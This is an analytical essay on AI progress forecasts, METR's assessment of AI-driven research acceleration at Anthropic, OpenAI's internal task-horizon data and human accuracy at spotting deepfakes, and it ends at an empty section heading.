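If most people get their answers from a few assistants, the same mistake could spread everywhere. If five friends each consult a different source that is right 90% of the time, and the sources err independently, the majority will be wrong only about 1% of the time. If they all ask the same assistant, and it is also right 90% of the time, they will all be wrong 10% of the time.

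Using several assistants helps only if they make different mistakes, and in the Brennan Center's tests most of the chatbots failed at the same task, recognising AI-made media. Checking an assistant against a newspaper may not always help either, because an article written with a chatbot may repeat the chatbot's error. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recently published American news articles.

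Political groups are already trying to influence the answers AI assistants give voters. On the left, Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director told The Atlantic, according to Xinhua. These efforts show that campaigns consider assistants worth influencing, but not that campaigns have made the answers less accurate.

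Marchal and colleagues also worry about deskilling, where people who leave the checking to AI may lose the ability to do it themselves and so become less likely to notice when an assistant is wrong. They propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to cope without AI.

When people rely on a few popular AI assistants, one advantage is that researchers can test those assistants before an election, as the Brennan Center did, and a company can correct an error for all its users at once. Nobody can test or correct a rumour this way once it has spread through thousands of private conversations.

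## How earlier forecasts have turned out

When Hinton said in 2023 that AI was advancing faster than expected, he was comparing it with his own earlier forecast of 30 to 50 years. He has also overestimated the pace of progress, once predicting that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts that prediction as a miss.

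### The dates and what they refer to

The table compares some well-known forecasts. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, and Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who takes part. The AI Futures Project's dates come from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and its August update. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compares two forecasts by Musk, who founded the AI company xAI.

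| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' surveys | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047, then 2042 in the next survey | Open |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Open |
| Metaculus | One system passes a long Turing test and several exams, and assembles a model car | October 2032 as of July 2026, after moving later in 2025–26 | Open |
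| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029, then mid-2028 (April 2026), then November 2027 (August 2026) | Open |
| Eli Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032, then mid-2030 (April 2026), then January 2030 (August 2026) | Open |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI, with no agreed test | 5 to 10 years away (December 2025), then 2028 or 2029 (October 2026) | Open |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 (said in April 2024) | Missed |
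| Elon Musk | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 (said in August 2026) | Open |

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. An AI that automated all programming in 2027 would prove Kokotajlo right, but it would not meet Metaculus's definition until it could also assemble the car. Definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the AI Futures Project expects AI that beats top experts at nearly everything to follow soon after the automated coder.

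A single date also doesn't show how unsure a forecaster is. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070, according to Lifland and colleagues. Kokotajlo's equivalent range ran only from January 2027 to April 2030.

When Kokotajlo's group published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, he thought 2027 was the most likely year for its main events, but his median was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He moved his dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The shift in April 2026 came partly from faster progress on METR's tests. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the date about six months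 earlier.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the main reason the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The assessment also surprised others who follow the field closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Test scores that forecasters underestimated

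Researchers can check forecasts of AI's test scores within a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions settled so far. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the scores AI actually reached.

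| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. But the three mistakes are hardly separate, since anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was bound to get all three wrong.

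Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 81%. A forecaster who graded her own 2025 predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence had somewhat overestimated test scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

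AI progress then exceeded forecasts again. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he was too cautious. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less.

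| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

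Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. He blames two mistakes. He had expected progress to fall back partway towards its pace before 2024, and he had misread how scores rise. On many tests it makes more sense to follow the odds of a correct answer than the percentage:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds that an AI solves a problem are the share of problems it solves divided by the share it doesn't. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, and so does going from 10% to 20%. If the odds keep doubling at a steady rate, the score rises slowly for a long time, then quickly through the middle, and levels off near 100%. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in nine months, which is about four and a half doublings. Someone who extended the early, slow part of the curve as a straight line would have predicted scores that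 were far too low.

His scoring is informal, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. Only five of his own forecasts were formal enough to grade. Three fell inside his stated range, and two were much too slow. His forecast that leading AI companies would have annualised revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026 is still open and may prove too high.

The failure to foresee AI's progress in mathematics is harder to explain away. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although mathematicians may need years to validate the proof fully. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure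 fantasy".

### Company leaders and the economy

Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He writes that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Their record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger. Of the five forecasts settled there by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

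These results are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the ledger but as a small error for Todd. The ledger also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Musk's prediction still does poorly under Todd's rule, because his deadline slipped by 24 months in the 28 months between April 2024 and August 2026.

The leaders did worse when they predicted what people would do with AI. In April 2025, Anthropic's head of information security expected AI employees with their own company accounts within a year, and Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) judged him "dead wrong". Altman said in 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. Reason's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come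 True* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He was preparing to sell shares in his company, which gave him a reason to sound less alarming. But Todd and most other forecasters had correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption.

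### How "AI 2027" has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compares actual progress on each numerical measure with the progress it had forecast in *AI 2027*. A pace of 1 means that progress matched the forecast, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The average pace for 2025 was about 0.65.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
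| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The group averaged whole categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 0.75.

The speed-up that AI gives to software research lowered the average, with a pace of only 0.17, though mostly because the group had misjudged the starting point. In an invented example, forecasters think AI already makes researchers 1.3 times as fast and expect this to reach 1.6 within a year, but it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.35. The gain of 0.3 matches their prediction, but measured from their mistaken starting point it is only 0.05, or 17% of the expected gain. One of the scenario's authors described the same problem in a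 reply to a critic on Second Thoughts. The scenario was written before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

A pace turns into a date by simple division:

actual waiting time = waiting time in the scenario / pace

The scenario's rapid jump from automated coding to superintelligence takes place during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the jump runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group estimated a later range, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

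The group later revised the pace to nearer 0.75, and in August 2026 it estimated 0.7 to 0.9. Yet in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. These findings can all be true, because the 2025 grade averages revenue, computing power, test scores and other measures over one year, whereas the November finding concerns a single measure nearly a year later.

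Progress can also be ahead of a forecast on one measure and behind it on another. A version of the group's model that matches the scenario's speed projects an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. If the 50% horizon in November was one working week, the 80% horizon was probably nearer ten hours, which is about a year behind at the recent rate of doubling.

The November lead is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and near the bottom of that range the lead could disappear. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points to evidence for slower progress. The length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied.

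### From test scores to dates

Todd's results show that many people underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but they don't show that 2050 is too late a forecast for AGI. Someone could have predicted every 2026 score correctly and still expect AI to need decades to handle the unfamiliar parts of most jobs. The surprise in mathematics is stronger evidence, though from only one field, because solving a famous problem is a real achievement that researchers had expected to be decades away.

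Forecasters have also sometimes expected AI progress too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts, who predicted six milestones too early and six too late.

A forecast can also get the trend right and still give a doubtful date. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and calculated when companies could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises most of her assumptions but judges her answer, the 2050s, about 20 years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so that verdict relies on today's forecasts. If they put AGI too early, her date may still prove accurate.

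Forecasts that don't define their terms can't be graded. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei said AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Supporters and critics could argue for years about whether that had happened. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned a similar forecast from Anthropic into a precise claim and gave it a 6% chance. Sceptics can be vague too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. If AI already speeds up research 1.7-fold, some people would call that prediction wrong today.

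### A forecast that could separate the two views

A useful test needs an outcome that the fast and slow views consider unequally likely. The standard rule for updating beliefs makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result on the fast view / probability on the slow view)

Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving by the end of 2027 is 60% on the fast view and 5% on the slow view. An arrival by then would shift the odds towards the fast view by a factor of 12. If none arrives, the odds shift towards the slow view by a factor of only 2.4 (95% divided by 40%), so a reader who began undecided would think the slow view about 70% likely. Mowshowitz similarly warns in *AI #194* that an uneventful 2027 should reduce the fast forecasters' credibility but not eliminate it.

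Smaller forecasts that can be checked sooner would provide more evidence. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project invited people to predict that year's AI test scores, revenue, research speed-up and public opinion, and those predictions can soon be graded. Test scores alone won't do much to settle the disagreement, because both sides now expect them to rise.

OpenAI's real research tasks would be a better test. In October 2026, its systems could complete tasks of about three hours half the time. By October 2027, that length will reach about 30 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, as it has on METR's tests, but only six hours if it doubles once a year. This difference is large enough to detect even with considerable measurement error, provided that OpenAI keeps the mix of tasks the same and lets outsiders check the grading.

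## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depend heavily on what METR found at Anthropic in autumn 2026. If AI has already made AI research much faster, the feedback loop that those forecasts assume has begun, though people are still part of it. If progress sped up for other reasons, the forecasts lose much of their support. The dispute is about AI-attributable acceleration, which is how much researchers' use of AI has sped up AI progress compared with its earlier pace.

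### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review, they saw test scores of unreleased models and figures for the computing power used in training, the gains from better algorithms, the amount of code that Anthropic's staff wrote and the company's spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

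One public estimate is that Anthropic's capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks in the year starting that month as in the previous two years.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the statistical interval, which covers noise in the scores but not doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

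Outsiders can't reproduce the acceleration estimate of 1.9 from public models. According to The Indian Express, it depends partly on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Adding these models raised the estimate from the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical document for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace.

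METR's judgement is worth taking seriously because, it says, most of those who worked on the project changed their minds after seeing the data, though they still disagree among themselves. Its researchers had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research gets harder and progress depends on computing power, so other inputs would have had to grow very fast to cause one.

METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, it found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to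 their models and data, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

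### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An acceleration of 1.9 means that progress is 0.9 times faster than before, so:

AI-attributable acceleration = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

This is roughly the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project uses. The 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 is a different quantity because it covers acceleration from every cause. METR calls the 80% very uncertain and says more firmly only that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The table shows how much this matters.

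| Total acceleration | If AI caused half of it | If AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 3 times | 2.0 times | 2.6 times |

The top row falls within the range that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for 2026 before the assessment. In the bottom row, AI has already at least doubled the pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI's share has grown since.

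METR says it could also be overestimating the acceleration if early growth was unusually slow. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards. If the company's normal pace was 13 points a year, the true acceleration is only a factor of about 1.5, rather than 1.9. Naam similarly argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company that is behind can gain quickly by adopting ideas that others have already proved.

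AI progress can also speed up without much help from AI, since one good idea can raise the pace for a while. AI probably did little of the research behind the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024, because the best models of that year could only manage tasks of well under an hour on METR's tests.

It therefore matters whether Anthropic's pace jumped once or is still rising. If it jumped from 1 to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there, the index gained 1.9 times its old yearly amount. If the pace instead climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 over the year, the index gained the same amount, because the average pace was also 1.9. But in the following year, the steady climb would bring 3.7 times the old yearly gain, almost twice as much as the single jump. One year of noisy scores may not be enough to tell which is happening. When Epoch AI studied whether capabilities had accelerated, it fitted eight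 kinds of curve to each set of data, including a straight line, a line with a break and a curve that keeps bending upwards.

METR's estimate could also be too low. It saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and gains on Anthropic's index have sometimes been smaller than gains in practical use. But the index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, so it could also overstate practical gains.

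### What employees' estimates are worth

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than 1.7. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By October, users of the best internal model put the figure at around 12 in informal Slack polls. METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

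Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what even the lower figure would mean if it applied to all the employees' work. AI tools would have to help Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour without AI, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

People may also confuse working faster with achieving more. In a survey of AI use in May, METR (2026) found that the median participant claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

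In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared programs as they did in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

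Research needs more than code, so faster coding speeds it up only in part. Suppose a researcher spends half her time programming and AI makes that half instantaneous. If each idea needs as much code as before, she can test twice as many ideas and writes twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code would then have to come mostly from writing more code for each idea. A commenter on Kwa's note described something similar in product development, where faster coding lets a team try more ideas without finding good ones much more often.

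The highest estimates, if true, would weaken the case for strong feedback. If employees were 12 times as productive and progress ran only 1.7 times as fast, then doubling research labour would raise the pace by only about 16%. This comparison is rough, partly because work done in October may not improve a finished model until months later. But anyone who accepts the employees' figure has to explain why progress sped up so much less than productivity.

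Controlled experiments can instead underestimate how much AI speeds up work. In a METR trial, software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, so its measured speed-up was probably too low.

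### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

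Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

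His argument is convincing for descriptions of methods, because publishing a better way to train models would help Anthropic's rivals. It is less convincing for overall figures, since a rival that learns Anthropic's algorithms are improving twice as fast as before still doesn't know how to improve its own. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and notes that OpenAI has published much more detail. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so evidence of rapid progress could appeal to investors, even though its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

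The analysis of bottlenecks may be the most important missing evidence. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of those limits changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Readers can't tell which details changed its view, or whether more might have changed it again.

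Publishing all the redacted evidence might not end the argument. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

Naam reaches a less dramatic view of AI's abilities from data on how OpenAI and Google use it in their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's monthly success rates from January to July on internal research tasks of different lengths. In November, it extended the series and revised the method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model.

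Naam estimates that Google's systems can complete tasks of about nine minutes with 80% success, compared with 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times Naam's figure) and six hours for Google (41 times). Those estimates are projections that use a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so an error of five points would double or halve the gap. Epoch AI's confidence interval for one model, Gemini 3 Pro, is nearly seven points wide.

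Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring the length of a task. METR's lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer would need, whereas an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's lengths reflect its own experts' time and the full factor of ten applies, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. The benchmark would then be a fair measure of AI against a capable newcomer, but automating OpenAI's research would mean replacing experts, so they are the relevant comparison.

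Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that a computer can grade, but a real request may be ambiguous, depend on a conversation from last week or turn out to be impossible.

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the AI uses. Without this adjustment, the gap would be even wider. He says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to ambiguous or impossible tasks. The table shows a hypothetical AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours on possible tasks, using the simple curve from the beginning with b = 1.

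| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | None |

The AI is equally good in every row. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, it has to succeed on about 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only when those tasks are short. A small error in estimating how many tasks are impossible can therefore change the 80% horizon severalfold, but has much less effect on the 50% horizon.

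### Whether real work is falling further behind

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, it will reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months, or around mid-2028. If it doubles only once a year, reaching that level will take about five years. Naam thinks the gap is widening, mainly because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October.

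OpenAI's results look better on longer tasks. Between March and October, its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, which nearly tripled their odds of success. If b were 1, the 50% horizon would also have nearly tripled, doubling every 4.6 months. But a 50% horizon of three hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes imply a flatter curve, with b at about 0.6, on which the 50% horizon doubled about every 2.8 months. METR's own figure of 3.6 months is between these estimates.

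This is a rough calculation from two data points, but it doesn't support a general claim that real work is falling behind. Naam could still be right about 80% success. Perhaps AI is getting better at long tasks while unclear requests and broken tools keep causing failures on short ones. Progress may also have slowed after June, or the measurements may miss some of it. As AI improves, researchers probably give it harder tasks of the same length, which holds down the success rate.

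Google's data can't help here, because one period shows only a level and not a rate of growth.

Even if Naam's 16 minutes is exactly right, AI could already have doubled the pace of some research. Suppose a researcher's work consists of 16-minute tasks, AI attempts each one almost instantly, and she needs four minutes to check the result. The AI fails one time in five, and then she does the task herself. Her average time per task is:

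4 + 0.2 × 16 = 7.2 minutes

She now works 2.2 times as fast, although the AI can't complete long tasks on its own. This fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than working independently. Even if the AI never failed, checking everything would limit her to four times her original speed. A larger speed-up would require the AI to handle longer tasks or need less checking.

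METR's finding about the present is therefore more secure than the forecasts others base on it. AI that reliably does short tasks can explain a 1.7-fold speedup, but a superhuman AI researcher would have to do long tasks too. METR expects fully autonomous work to play a larger role soon. Naam's data give reason to doubt that this will happen by 2027.

### Spending as the cause

The acceleration could also come from faster growth in spending and other inputs, which the economists Imas and Garicano point to. Naam notes that their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

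Their explanation doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Money also pays for researchers, data, experiments and practice environments for reinforcement learning. If doubling research effort multiplies the pace by about 1.4, then tripling it beyond its usual growth would multiply the pace by 1.7 without any help from AI.

The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays for the computing power that runs thousands of copies of Claude on research tasks, an economist can count that work as spending and METR can count the same work as AI doing research. The forecasts depend on how much research each dollar buys. If the company gets more research only because it spends more, progress will slow when its budget stops growing so fast. If better models produce more research per dollar, progress can keep speeding up on the same budget.

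Revenue partly connects the two, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power. But total revenue growth can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd calculated in spring 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of it. Progress in the world's best models can likewise appear to speed up when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one. METR's result avoids this problem because it follows a single company.

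### Measurements that would decide it

The most direct measure of faster research would be how quickly the computing power a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance falls. If better algorithms used to cut that amount threefold a year and now cut it ninefold, research on algorithms is moving twice as fast, because a ninefold cut is two successive threefold cuts. METR saw data on algorithmic efficiency at Anthropic. The company could publish the yearly ratios without revealing its methods, and an outside auditor could confirm that the performance target and the method of counting computing power hadn't changed.

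Those ratios would show whether research has sped up but not why. To isolate AI's contribution, a company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one for several months. The teams would commit to their projects beforehand, so nobody could hold back the tasks AI helps with most. Developers who refuse to work without AI would have less reason to object to using the previous model. Both groups would need the same budget for experiments, and auditors would compare research results rather than lines of code. A company racing its competitors may not want to give half its researchers a worse tool, but even a small trial would provide better evidence than polling employees on Slack.

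Tracking OpenAI's real research tasks for another year would also test Naam's claim, provided OpenAI removes the impossible tasks beforehand and publishes the 80% horizon as well as the 50% one. If Google and Anthropic published the same figures, readers could tell whether OpenAI is typical.

Some of the evidence already exists, but access to it is limited. McCandlish thinks METR's work shows the value of embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with continuing access to a company. Anthropic has promised to accept such evaluators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Either route would let more people check METR's judgement without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

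## Whether people recognise synthetic content and what fakes do to trust

Researchers can test Hinton's warning about truth more directly than his warning about speed. They show people genuine and synthetic items, ask which are which, and compare their accuracy with chance, which is 50% if half of the items are fake. Other experiments measure what people believe after a warning about AI, or after a politician calls a genuine recording a fake.

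### How often people spot a fake

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, whose preprint was titled *As good as chance*. They define deepfakes as AI-generated media designed to look real. The papers' 86,155 participants were right about 55% of the time, according to *Deepfake detection benchmark*, a summary on the blog of Ceartas, a vendor.

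That review covers research up to October 2024, when the programs that make fakes were less advanced. Two newer experiments with still pictures had very different results. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to sort real photographs from images made with the program Midjourney, 20 pictures at a time. They were right 54% of the time and improved little when they repeated the test.

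*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a large online experiment in which people judged portraits one at a time. The fakes came from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which appears to reanalyse the same data, reports 85.7% accuracy on real portraits and 84.7% on AI portraits. The table also includes a large 2024 cross-country study, described in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026).

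| Medium | Test | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Cross-country study, 2024 | Often at or below chance | *Can You Trust What You See?* |
| Voice | Review of studies up to 2024 | 62% | Diel and colleagues |
| Video | Review of studies up to 2024 | 57% | Diel and colleagues |
| Image | Review of studies up to 2024 | 53% | Diel and colleagues |
| Image | Difficult pictures, 2025 | 54% | Pavão |
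| Image | Portraits, 2026 | About 85% | *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* |

The two newer results probably differ so much because Pavão deliberately picked difficult pictures. The program matters too, since people caught 88.9% of the Imagen portraits but only 80.4% of those from ChatGPT. No single figure therefore describes how well people detect AI images. Someone who wants to deceive can make a hundred images and use only the most convincing one, so Pavão's test may be the better guide to deliberate deception. Neither experiment measured how well people detect the latest synthetic voices and videos.

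### Why accuracy alone misleads

The Ceartas blog also reports that people detect only 25% of high-quality fake videos. That is well below the rate expected from guessing, but it means little unless we also know how often the same people accept genuine videos. Someone who assumes that every video is real detects no fakes but is right about every genuine video. In the cross-country study, for example, participants tended to take AI-made items for human work, which lowers their score on fakes and raises it on genuine items.

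Warnings cause the opposite problem, because they can make readers doubt true items as well as false ones. Suppose readers accept 70% of true items and 30% of false ones. After a warning about fakes, they accept 50% of the true items and 20% of the false ones. They now believe fewer falsehoods, but their discernment, the gap between the two rates, has fallen from 40 points to 30. Whether their accuracy rises or falls depends on what share of the items is false.

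| Share of items that are false | Correct before the warning | Correct after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% | 74% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% |
| 10% | 70% | 53% |

The warning improves people's accuracy only if more than two thirds of what they see is false. Most of what they read in the news is true, so in daily life the warning would cause more mistakes.

Psychologists often use another measure, which comes from signal detection theory and separates the ability to tell items apart from a general tendency to say "fake":

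d′ = z(share of false items called fake) − z(share of true items called fake)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell the items apart. The warned readers in the example also do worse on this measure, falling from 1.05 to 0.84. The accuracy figures for the portraits correspond to a d′ of about 2.1.

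### Whether training, motivation or context helps

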